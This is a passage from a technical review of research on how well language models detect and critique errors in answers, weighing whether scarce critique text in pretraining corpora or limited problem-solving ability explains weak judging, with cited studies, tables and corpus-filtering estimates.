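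Other work also finds reflection in base models, but it is rare without prompting. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model reflected spontaneously in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's internal activations nonetheless differed between reflective and unreflective states, so the model represented the distinction even though it rarely reflected. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several earlier studies that find reflection in the base versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, though reflection alone did not raise accuracy in those models. Some researchers still say such behavior emerges in reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* objects that they do not report how often the base model already used the words that mark it.

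The contrast between Qwen and Llama in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues suggests that corpora may also differ in how well they teach reflection.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

If pretraining gives models some error-detection ability that they seldom show, they should have information about flaws that they do not put into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write answers, judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and write critiques of answers. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

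To compare the last two abilities on a single scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and then choose between them in two ways:

- *By verdict.* The model estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
- *By critique.* The model writes a critique of each answer. A person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the milder one wins.

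They then measured the quality of the chosen answers, in part by how often the chosen answer beat an unselected answer from the same model. Choosing at random would win 50% of the time, and choosing perfectly would win at most 75%. The gap between discriminating and critiquing is how much better the answers chosen using the model's verdicts are than those chosen using its critiques.

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

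Among the artificial tasks, the gap was also positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the answer must make every clause of a formula true, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading test. A negative gap can arise because, when answers are chosen by critique, someone who knows the truth checks each critique and discards the invalid ones. The model's verdicts get no such check. On RACE, for example, the model can guess which question was answered wrongly and suggest another option, and the check will catch most bad guesses. The positive gap for summaries is more impressive because this check made a positive gap harder to find.

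But the positive gap could come from something other than unspoken knowledge about flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a particular human writer's style and learn that this writer's summaries tend to draw complaints. It could then judge a summary correctly without having found anything wrong with it. They expect this sort of shortcut on realistic tasks but not on the artificial ones.

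Part of the gap may also come from allowing the model only one critique per answer. A summary can have several faults, and a single critique might address only a trivial one. When people rated eight critiques of each answer, or when the model first picked the most helpful of eight, choosing answers by their critiques worked better.

The models of 2022 were far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little about today's models from the size of the gap. GPT-5.5 also scored lower when Kong and colleagues required the right location and reasons in addition to a correct verdict. That drop looks similar, but the added requirement could not have raised the score, and some of the drop may come from verdicts that were correct by luck.

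### Confidence signals inside the model

More recent evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and finally asked for a second answer.

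Gemma got 75.5% right at the first attempt and 79.2% at the second. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a balanced F1 of about 48, slightly worse than random guessing, although the model can clearly distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Its bias toward approval hides part of this ability, as with the judges in the previous section's table. The bias was weaker when Gemma judged wrong answers it had not written.

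In its second answers, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers that it had just marked correct, but almost none of the right ones. So something in the model sometimes distinguished wrong answers from right ones, even when its verdict on both was "correct".

Kumaran and colleagues looked for this signal in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. They focused on the line break right after the answer, where the model has read the question and the answer but not yet the request to check the answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations there to predict which of its own wrong answers the model would reject.

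The probe had an AUROC of 0.958, meaning a 95.8% chance of ranking a randomly chosen rejected answer above a randomly chosen approved one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its answer tokens reached 0.715.

The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether that verdict is correct. A score this high shows that the verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it, but it does not show that the model has detected the errors it goes on to approve.

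A second probe bears more directly on hidden knowledge. It predicted whether Gemma's new answer would be right in the 856 cases where the model changed a wrong answer. The probe scored 0.614, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. This signal is weak, but similar probes scored 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models therefore carry some information about which errors they can fix that is not reflected in their stated confidence.

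Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens did not predict which ones it would reject (0.481), while its stated confidence did to some extent (0.737). This complicates the argument that next-token prediction alone equips a model to judge. Token probabilities do carry information about errors, since across all the questions they were about as good as stated confidence at predicting whether the first answer was correct. But Gemma seems to rely on something else when it rejects a wrong answer.

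An intervention by Kumaran and colleagues supports the idea that the model uses the signal at the line break. Scrambling the model's view of its answer nearly eliminated its ability to detect errors, and restoring the original activations only at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing those activations from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

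### Why the gap can be read both ways

People who think pretraining already teaches error detection see these gaps as evidence of latent ability. In their view, the model has the information, and later training only needs to bring it out. The gains Kong and colleagues got from training a small judge fit this reading.

Someone who blames missing critique text can accept all of that and would expect the signal to be unspoken. A model that has seen many good and bad answers but few explanations of what is wrong with the bad ones might well learn to tell them apart without learning to say why. The two sides disagree mainly about how much critique a model needs before it can put the signal into words.

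The training that Saunders and colleagues gave their models complicates both readings. The models had trained on 15,277 critiques of summaries and about 19,000 critiques for other tasks, yet the gap for summaries remained. So a modest amount of practice does not always get a model to express what it can detect. A defender of the missing-practice reading could reply that the models had seen about twice as many verdicts on summaries as critiques of them, so they still had more practice at verdicts.

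That reply does not work for the artificial tasks. Each used the same training mix of 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques, yet the gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition and RACE, so the amount of critique practice cannot explain the difference. The nature of the task must matter too, and some flaws may be hard for anyone to explain. Saunders and colleagues observe that people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to say why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

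Both models that Kumaran and colleagues tested had already undergone instruction training, so the confidence signal might come from pretraining, from instruction training, or from both. Running the same probes on checkpoints from before instruction training, such as those of OLMo 2, would show whether pretraining alone produces the signal.

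## The view that judging is limited by problem-solving ability

The other main rival to the data-composition explanation is that models judge answers badly because they can't solve the problem or don't know the facts, so they have nothing sound to compare the answer with. Similarly, someone who can't multiply 7 by 24 will struggle to see that 148 is wrong, however many marked exercises they have read. If so, more critique text would do little good, and judging would improve only through whatever makes models better at solving problems.

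The view can't hold for every task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Filling in a hard Sudoku grid may take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute. Factual recall is different, because checking a date requires knowing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) draws this distinction and reports that models tend to judge well on the tasks they solve well.

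### Two benchmarks named CriticBench

Some of the early evidence comes from two benchmarks that share a name. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built the first from answers to GSM8K, short programming tasks (HumanEval) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Google's PaLM 2 models, in five sizes, wrote 780,000 answers, and the benchmark keeps 3,000 of them. Luo and colleagues picked wrong answers that were likely to convince, such as the most common wrong answer to a question or a program that passed most of its tests. The judge had to reason about an answer before giving a verdict, and only the verdict counted.

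Models of medium size or smaller performed at about chance level. Of the models with no training beyond pretraining, only the largest, PaLM 2-L, did clearly better than chance on mathematics and TruthfulQA, and even it scored only 54.14% on code. The code result is some evidence against the data-composition explanation, which predicts that models should judge code relatively well. But code may have been hard to judge because the wrong programs often failed only in unusual cases and the judges could not run them.

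Luo and colleagues also measured how certain a model was about each question. They sampled many answers and compared how often the most common answer (f₁) and the second most common (f₂) appeared:

certainty = −log(f₂ / f₁).

Models were more often wrong on questions where their certainty was low, and they were also worse at judging answers to those questions, as expected if problem-solving ability limits judging.

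When the PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but models of every size stayed near chance on TruthfulQA. The proposed explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics mostly come from slips, which the model can catch when it checks the answer, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false information the model has learned, which also affects its judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure when one model judges another. The judge tends to approve wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same provider.

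The second benchmark, *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), is broader. It uses questions from 15 datasets in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and simple algorithmic tasks. Seventeen models judged about 3,800 answers collected from eight models. Most of the 17 also answered the questions themselves and tried to correct the given answers. The table shows some of the results from prompts that included worked examples. The judging score is an F1 for spotting wrong answers, on which random guessing gets 50.80. The other two columns are accuracies, and 48.37% of the given answers were right before correction.

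| Model | Solving | Judging | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 86.04 | 69.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 59.88 | 51.24 |
| Mixtral-8×7b, base | 58.43 | 63.98 | 49.78 |
| LLaMA-2-70b, base | 55.53 | 52.48 | 46.93 |
| Mistral-7b, base | 47.37 | 55.70 | 42.61 |
| Phi-2 | 45.23 | 25.78 | 45.39 |
| LLaMA-2-13b, base | 39.37 | 32.47 | 45.78 |

Lin, Gou and colleagues describe the relation between solving and judging as linear. Across the 15 models with scores for both, the correlation is about 0.80, or 0.67 without GPT-4. Correction was less closely related to solving, and in this setting only four models' corrections were right more often than the original answers.

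Stronger models were generally better judges, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. However, some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did, or better. Solving ability alone doesn't explain this, because the stronger model solves more of the questions. Shared errors might explain it, since a model judging its own answers is more likely to repeat the mistakes in them than any other model is.

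### Sorting problems by whether the model solved them

A correlation across models shows that good solvers tend to be good judges, but not whether a given model misjudges the same problems it fails to solve. One can test this by having a model solve each problem and separately judge someone else's answer to it, then sorting the problems into four cells by whether the model's solution and judgment were correct. The table does this for two imaginary judges, using invented numbers.

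| | Judge A, right verdict | Judge A, wrong verdict | Judge B, right verdict | Judge B, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (120 problems) | 118 | 2 | 96 | 24 |
| Unsolved (80 problems) | 42 | 38 | 64 | 16 |

Each judge gives the right verdict on 160 of the 200 problems. Judge A is almost always right about problems it can solve and close to guessing on the rest. This pattern fits the solving view and counts against the scarcity view, because a model that lacks practice at judging should also make mistakes on problems it can solve. Judge B is right 80% of the time whether or not it solved the problem. It misjudges 24 problems that it solved, which counts against the solving view because it had what it needed to reach the right verdict.

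The test can mislead because people and models tend to get the same problems right. Suppose that 96 of the 120 answers to problems the judge solved are right, but only 24 of the 80 answers to problems it didn't solve are. A judge that approves every answer will then be correct on 80% of the solved problems and 30% of the unsolved ones, so its judging will seem to depend heavily on its solving. To avoid this, the judge's accuracy on solved and unsolved problems has to be compared separately for right answers and wrong answers.

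### What same-problem studies find

In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) ran this kind of test on 800 ProcessBench items. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had to solve each problem and, separately, find the first error in a given solution, which is the benchmark's usual task.

| Model and problem set | Correct judgments on solved problems (%) | Correct judgments on unsolved problems (%) |
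|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5 | 24.6 |

The trap could account for most of these gaps, so they may be weaker support for the solving view than they appear. On MATH, GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the error-free solutions but only 7.4% of the faulty ones. If about 79% of the solutions to problems it solved were error-free, compared with about 22% of the solutions to problems it failed to solve, those two accuracy rates alone would produce nearly the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues also caution that problem difficulty may influence both solving and judging.

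Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. The two models found the first error in at most 10% of faulty solutions, although GPT-4o did far better when Zheng and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. In one example, GPT-4 described the mistake that the annotators had marked but called it step 3 instead of step 2. ProcessBench numbers steps from zero, so some of these failures may be due to mismatched step numbers.

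Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) address the trap directly in *Do Before You Judge*. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and judge answers by three weaker models. Before any correction, the results resembled those in the table above. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B got a judging F1 of 88.75 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on the others.

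They then calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the judged answer was right. Let G record whether the judge solved the question, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the answer it judged was right. The partial correlation is

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √{[1 − r(G,A)²] · [1 − r(J,A)²]}.

Lin, Wei and colleagues report 33 of these correlations, one for each of the 11 judges on each of three datasets. Twenty-five were below 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5. They conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

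That conclusion goes too far. Suppose that a judge approves an answer only if it matches the judge's own solution. If the right option is D, the judge wrongly believes it is C, and the answer to be judged is B, the judge correctly rejects B despite getting the question wrong. With ten options, this will happen often, and it weakens the correlation even for a judge whose verdicts depend completely on its solving.

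Another of their results is harder for the solving view to explain. By the same reasoning, a judge that compares answers with its own should reject every wrong answer to a question it has solved. Yet on MMLU-Pro, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on wrong answers to questions they had solved, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better. Some of these errors may occur because the judge solved the question by luck and would fail on another attempt. But most of the judges also leaned toward approval, and a lack of solving ability doesn't explain that bias on questions they can answer.

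Lin, Wei and colleagues also tried putting the judge's earlier answer in the prompt as a reference, which raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, models that could answer more than half of the questions judged better with this reference. Apparently the models had not been fully using their ability to solve the questions when they judged.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, find a pattern that fits the solving view better. They tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, judges approved fewer of the right answers, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. A judge that compares each answer with its own would behave roughly this way, because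 when its own answer is wrong, it rejects right answers but seldom approves wrong ones.

On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, but on easy problems extra solving ability made little difference. How hard it was to reject a wrong answer depended mainly on the strength of the model that wrote it.

A result from Hard2Verify also conflicts with the strict view that a model can judge only what it can solve. Pandit and colleagues had three leading models judge the steps of their own solutions to competition problems. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. They could therefore find errors in their solutions to problems they had not solved cleanly.

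### Missing material and missing skill

A judge can also go wrong because it hasn't been given the source material that the answer must agree with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) isolates this cause by giving the same judge the same task with and without that material.

In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't give enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a price range per square foot. However good it was at judging or problem-solving, the judge couldn't have known what was in a passage it hadn't seen.

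Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, assessed 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact collection. Without the source document, their balanced accuracies (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) were between 0.565 and 0.587. With the document, they were between 0.775 and 0.795, so the worst judge with it did far better than the best judge without it. The document helped in all 11 parts of the collection. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the source. Their theory should also be treated with caution, because only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set.

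Errors of this kind support neither the solving view nor the scarcity view, so a fair test should first give the judge all the information it needs. Any remaining errors then come from a lack of skill. The pencil problem, for example, already contains all the necessary information.

In the study, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, revised its solutions to GSM8K problems after a judge had commented on them. Gemini and Claude Haiku judged from the same material, which included the problem statement. The share of correct solutions fell by 2.0 percentage points after Gemini's comments, which is within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 points after Claude Haiku's. The difference between these judges must come from skill, though the experiment can't show whether that skill is solving or judging.

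Giving the judge a correct answer tests this view more directly, because it removes much of the need to solve the problem. On HaluEval QA, a set of questions with one correct answer each, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.919 when it received the reference answer. This increase somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because correct answers in this set repeat the reference and are easy to approve.

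For news summaries, giving the judge a good human-written reference summary didn't help. The judge scored 0.565 with only the summary under review and 0.552 when it also had the reference. With the original article it scored 0.769, but adding the reference lowered this to 0.618. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge tended to object to true sentences that the reference left out. So even a model that can write a good summary may judge other summaries badly if it treats its own as the only correct one.

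Olympiad proofs seem to fall somewhere in between. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, models graded better with a reference solution and marking scheme, but still not as well as human graders.

### The scarcity side's reply

The correlation between solving and judging is consistent with the view that a lack of critique text limits judging. Larger models usually train on more text, which contains more worked solutions and more critiques, so both abilities could improve together even if each depended on its own kind of data. Finding a separate effect of critique text would require comparing models that solve problems equally well but were trained on different amounts of it.

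The results from Lin, Gou and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind. Phi-2 solved 45.23% of the questions, about as many as Mistral-7b, but its judging score was less than half of Mistral-7b's. Phi-2's developers trained it on high-quality web text and machine-written textbooks and exercises, and Lin, Gou and colleagues suggest that this training may be why it judges badly. Textbooks contain many finished solutions and presumably few marked errors, so the suggestion fits the scarcity view. But Phi-2 scored far below random guessing, probably because it approved too many answers or handled the prompt badly. The prompt can make a large difference. Vicuna-13b rejected 22.04% of the answers with one prompt and 4.8% with another, when 51.63% were wrong.

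Two models trained to write critiques are somewhat better evidence. Auto-J and UltraCM, each with 13 billion parameters, scored 65.29 and 61.11 on judging. The best score for LLaMA-2-13b-chat, a general model of the same size, was 58.41. GPT-3.5 scored 59.88 with worked examples but 69.94 when asked for only a verdict, so it isn't clear that the small critics beat it. Lin, Gou and colleagues also give no problem-solving scores for the two critics, so their training may have improved their problem solving too.

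The two-by-two table suggests a cleaner experiment, in which Judge B trains on more critiques but still solves the same 120 problems. If a lack of critique text was holding it back, it should start to judge correctly some of the 24 problems that it solves but misjudges. If its solving ability was the limit, the extra critiques should change little, and only more practice at solving should improve its verdicts. Both kinds of training might help, in which case solving and judging would still be correlated. Judge A solves but misjudges only 2 problems, so critiques could help it much only if they taught it to find errors in solutions to problems it can't solve.

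## How much critique text web corpora contain

The scarcity view depends on the claim that pretraining text contains few critiques. Counting critiques could settle whether this is true, but they are hard to count. The most relevant counts measure something slightly different, such as how often writers check their own work or what kinds of page a corpus contains.

### Self-checking in mathematical web pages

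The most direct count comes from Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama. To find out how often ordinary training text shows the habits that Qwen had and Llama mostly lacked, they randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They then had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, count the instances of four habits in each document. Two of the habits concern errors. Verification means checking an intermediate result ("Let's verify this result by..."), and backtracking means abandoning an approach after noticing that it has failed ("This approach won't work because...").

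Gandhi and colleagues found that both "appear infrequently", even in text chosen for its mathematics, and concluded that standard pretraining gives models little exposure to them. They chart the average number of instances per document but give no figures in the text. An average also doesn't show how the instances are distributed. Ten instances in 100 documents could be spread across ten documents or all be in one.

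They set out to count cases of writers checking or abandoning their own work, not critiques of someone else's answer, grades or bare verdicts. Someone who substitutes x = 3 back into an equation and finds that it holds has verified a result without criticizing anything. A teacher's note that step 2 is wrong fits neither the definition of verification nor that of backtracking well, though the classifier may have counted some such notes as backtracking because they contradict an earlier step and replace it. The finding is weaker evidence for a shortage of critique than for the conjecture by Ye and colleagues that authors seldom leave a mistake in place and correct it in the next sentence.

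It also covers only a small part of the web. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labeled 23.6 billion web documents by subject, format and quality in *Essential-Web v1.0*. About 116 million of them, just under 0.5%, had mathematics as a main or secondary subject.

### How false alarms distort the count

Gandhi and colleagues report no error rate for their classifier. When something is rare, the error rate can matter more than the sample size. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 contains a critique, and a classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other documents. In a sample of 200,000, it will flag 200 documents that contain a critique and about 2,000 that don't. A researcher who counted every flagged document would estimate the share at 1.1%, eleven times the true share.

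If the researcher knows how often the classifier errs, a simple formula corrects for this:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (t − f).

Here f is the share of documents without a critique that the classifier wrongly flags, and t is the share of documents with a critique that it catches. With f at 1% and t at 100%, the formula recovers the true share of 0.1%. But a researcher who believed that f was 0.9% would get 0.2%, twice the true figure. Even after checking 10,000 critique-free documents by hand, the researcher would have an estimate of f with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the error in this example.

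Reading a sample of the flagged documents takes less work. A reader would find a real critique in about 45 of 500 chosen at random, which puts the total at roughly 200, give or take 30. This estimate leaves out critiques that the classifier missed, so in practice it is a lower limit.

If the classifier missed many short or informal checks, verification and backtracking could be considerably more common than the chart suggests. False positives don't weaken the finding that these habits are infrequent, because they can only make a habit look more common than it is.

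An error rate of 1% would be good for recognizing critiques on web pages. Hojel and colleagues compared labels from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of their 12 categories, the models agreed least on whether a page was technically correct, with a kappa of 0.52 on a random sample. Recognizing a critique is a different task, but it also requires some understanding of what is right and wrong on the page.

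### Comment threads, question pages and reviews

Another approach is to count the pages where critique is likely to appear. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats in *Organize the Web*. They used large models to label a sample of pages, then trained a small model on those labels to sort the rest. In three of the formats, people often judge things in public.

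Wettig and colleagues also measured how the mix changes when a quality filter keeps only the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens. They tested the FineWeb-Edu filter, which rates pages for educational value, and the DataComp-LM filter, which was used to select OLMo 2's web text.

| Format | Before filtering (% of text) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After the DataComp-LM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
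| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.8 | 16.2 |

This helps show whether the web text used to train the OLMo 2 models was unusually rich in criticism, which the OLMo 2 experiment left open. The DataComp-LM filter raises the share of discussion by about half, perhaps because the filter was trained partly on Reddit answers. OLMo 2's web text therefore probably contained more argument than a random sample of the web. A corpus filtered with FineWeb-Edu would contain much less.

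These shares measure page formats, so the share of critique could be higher or lower than 11.0%. Many comments agree with the post, tell a joke or change the subject, and a Yelp review judges a restaurant rather than an answer. But each page gets only one label, for its most prominent format, so the comments below a news article count as part of the article. Blogs, essays and research papers also contain criticism.

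The smaller shares are uncertain because false alarms could make up much of them. On pages that the large model labeled with high confidence, the small model's format label matched 91.8% of the time overall, but only 80.5% for the worst format. If the small model mislabeled just 1% of other pages as question-and-answer forums, those errors alone could account for the whole 0.8%.

Some Essential-Web labels come closer to critique. One covers reviews and criticism, such as film critiques and product reviews. Another covers pages whose author makes judgments based on criteria, and a third covers pages with serious technical errors. A film review might get the first two labels, and a badly wrong solution might get the third. But no label identifies pages that contain both a flawed answer and an explanation of the flaw.

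Another possible way to estimate the amount of critique text is to count phrases that critiques use. The search tool infini-gram can count how often an exact phrase occurs in open corpora of trillions of tokens. However, a search for "there is a mistake in" would also find complaints about phone bills, and it would miss the critique of the pencil solution, which doesn't use those words. Turning the count into an estimate would require knowing what share of critiques contain the phrase and what share of its uses are critiques.

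### Where people publish critiques

Direct practice at judging requires the problem, the attempt and the verdict on the same page, and natural sources of critique vary widely in whether they keep the three together.

Comments on Stack Exchange are the best example of critique that appears alongside the text it criticizes. The question, the answer and any complaint about the answer share a page, and the study of obsolete answers found that the author often leaves the answer unchanged after a complaint. The page also shows readers' votes and which answer was accepted. This information is easily lost when the page is converted to plain text, because the check mark for an accepted answer may be an icon and a vote count may become a number with no label.

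In code review, programmers comment on particular lines of a proposed change. These comments are often excellent critique, specific and followed by a correction, but they are usually stored on a discussion page outside the program's files. A dataset of source files will contain the program after review, but not the objections that shaped it. Hojel and colleagues trained two base models, one of them on equal parts web text and Python files from public repositories. The Python half presumably added a lot of finished code and very little review.

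Published peer review has a similar problem. Some conferences post their reviews online, but the paper is normally a separate file, so a crawler that collects both will store them as two documents. A model trained on the review alone would learn that "the proof of Lemma 3 has a gap" without seeing Lemma 3. Wikipedia's talk pages are also separate from its articles, and finding an error and its correction in the edit history requires comparing successive versions.

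Forums devoted to critique are the most concentrated source of critique text. On the Reddit forum r/photocritique, photographers post pictures and ask for comments. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 of its posts with three critiques each, a total of 3,681 critiques averaging 54 words. The critics tend to pick out a few problems and suggest fixes. The training data for Shepherd, a model that writes critiques, also came partly from forums.

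A text corpus would keep these critiques but lose the photographs. Ghiasvand and colleagues had models that can process images write critiques of the same posts, then measured how similar they were to the human ones. The similarity scores barely changed when the models were given only the title and text of the post. The experiment did not involve pretraining, but it suggests that a model could learn the style of critique from such text without learning to find faults.

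Competent critics on the forum also often disagree about the same photograph, as expected in matters of taste. This makes their critiques less useful for teaching a model to find errors in a proof, where there is usually a right answer.

### What corpus builders remove

Corpus builders discard most of the web pages they collect. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 Common Crawl snapshots and kept 23.6 billion, or 9.5%.

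| Step | Pages removed at this step (%) | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies within a snapshot | 32.1 | 168.7 |
| Exact copies across snapshots | 45.6 | 91.7 |
| Near-copies within a snapshot | 23.1 | 70.5 |
| Pages not in English | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| Pages that fail the quality rules | 32.1 | 23.6 |

Removing exact copies loses no critique, since one copy always stays. Removing near-copies is riskier, because an error and its correction are often near-copies of each other. The method compares short fingerprints of two pages, arranged in 14 groups of nine, and treats the pages as duplicates if all nine fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the number of short phrases the pages share divided by the number that occur in either, the probability of a match is

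P = 1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴.

For two pages with an s of 0.5, this is about 3%, rising to 44% at 0.7 and 99.9% at 0.9. Fixing one wrong number in a long solution changes very few phrases, so if both versions appear in the same snapshot, one of them will almost certainly be removed. The same can happen to two copies of a page if only one has a short comment pointing out the mistake.

If the crawler saved the wrong version of a page one year and the corrected version the next, both survive deduplication, because Hojel and colleagues look for near-copies only within a snapshot. But the two versions are then separate documents, and nothing marks either as wrong.

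The quality rules also reject any document of fewer than 50 words. The critique of the pencil solution has 27 words, counting symbols, so it would fail on its own, but with the problem and the wrong solution it has 74 and would pass. Whole web pages are usually long enough, but many forum critiques would not be if a corpus stored each comment separately. Another rule rejects pages on which repeated phrases make up more than about half of the text, so a long thread in which every reply quotes all the earlier ones could fail.

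The quality filters that Wettig and colleagues tested remove far more. Before filtering, the three discussion formats in the table of formats held about 22 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter left about 1.7 billion, and the DataComp-LM filter about 4.9 billion. The DataComp-LM filter raised the share of discussion in the corpus but still discarded more than three quarters of the discussion text, because Wettig and colleagues kept only 15% of all the text. A developer who starts with more web text can keep more discussion, but the fraction kept still depends on the filter.

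Some filters select for correctness. To build a mathematics dataset, Hojel and colleagues kept comment sections and question forums, but only pages that their classifier had labeled "Highly Correct" or "Exceptionally Correct". A page that shows a wrong solution and then explains the error might well get a lower label because of the error, and the filter would then discard the explanation too. How often this happens would depend on whether the classifier distinguishes between mistakes that someone has pointed out and mistakes that nobody has noticed.

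Their larger dataset for science and technology includes comment sections and question forums about programming. For medicine, engineering and the other sciences, it excludes both and uses formats such as research papers and reference articles. The exclusion probably makes the medical text more accurate, but training on this dataset would expose a model to people correcting each other's code much more often than each other's reasoning about medicine.

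These choices make sense given how the builders measure success. Hojel and colleagues trained models on their datasets and tested them on exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Wettig and colleagues tuned their mix of formats for two question-answering benchmarks. The best mix for both contained almost no user reviews and reduced comment sections from 8.3% to 6.2%, but raised question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.8%. Neither group tested whether the models could judge an answer. If critique text helps with judging but not with answering, builders who rely on such tests would have no reason to notice its loss.

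### From a share to an amount

The earlier objection about small shares of vast corpora was based on 1 token in 100,000 belonging to a critique. If the share is 1 in 10,000, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens holds 1 billion critique tokens, or about 10 million critiques of 100 tokens each. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too low. If 1% of the text in comment sections and question-and-answer forums criticized an answer, the share before quality filtering would be about 9 in 10,000.

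A billion tokens would be spread across every subject that people argue about online. Wettig and colleagues put 4.1% of their text under science and technology, which includes mathematics, compared with 23.3% under entertainment, politics and sports combined. They found that topic and format are nearly independent, so comment sections probably have roughly the same mix of topics. If so, they contain nearly six times as much discussion of those three subjects as of science and technology.

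If mathematics makes up the same share of critiques as it does of web documents, at most 0.5%, then up to 50,000 of the 10 million critiques would be about mathematics. Kong and colleagues trained their judge on many fewer, but those came from experts and concerned advanced proofs, while many of the 50,000 would concern homework.

The critiques would also be spread thinly during training. Hojel and colleagues trained their base models on batches of 2 million tokens, adjusting the parameters after each batch. If critiques make up 1 token in 10,000, each batch would contain about two of them, and a critique about mathematics would appear roughly once in 100 batches. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, trained their judge almost entirely on critiques. Only experiments can show whether a model learns less from critiques when they are this diluted.

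None of these projects estimated the share of critique, and the figures they give are compatible with shares that differ by a factor of ten or more. Even so, unless critique is much rarer in public discussion than everyday experience suggests, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains hundreds of millions of tokens of it, and probably billions. The claim that models are trained on almost no critique is therefore hard to defend. It is more plausible that they are trained on little critique of the kind that would help them judge difficult technical work, in which an expert explains what is wrong with an answer on the same page.

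How critique is spread across fields matters most for this narrower claim, and researchers could measure it most easily. The Essential-Web labels are public, so someone could draw equal samples of forum pages about programming, mathematics and medicine, and have people mark the passages that explain an error in an answer on the page. A few thousand pages from each field would probably be enough to show whether programmers leave more critique in public than mathematicians or doctors.

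## What happens when errors and corrections are added to pretraining

If web text contains too little useful critique to teach a model to judge, adding more to pretraining should help. Several researchers have added errors, corrections or checking to the training text, or have used a judge to guide training. Most then measured how well the model solved problems or wrote, which is only indirect evidence of how well it judges.

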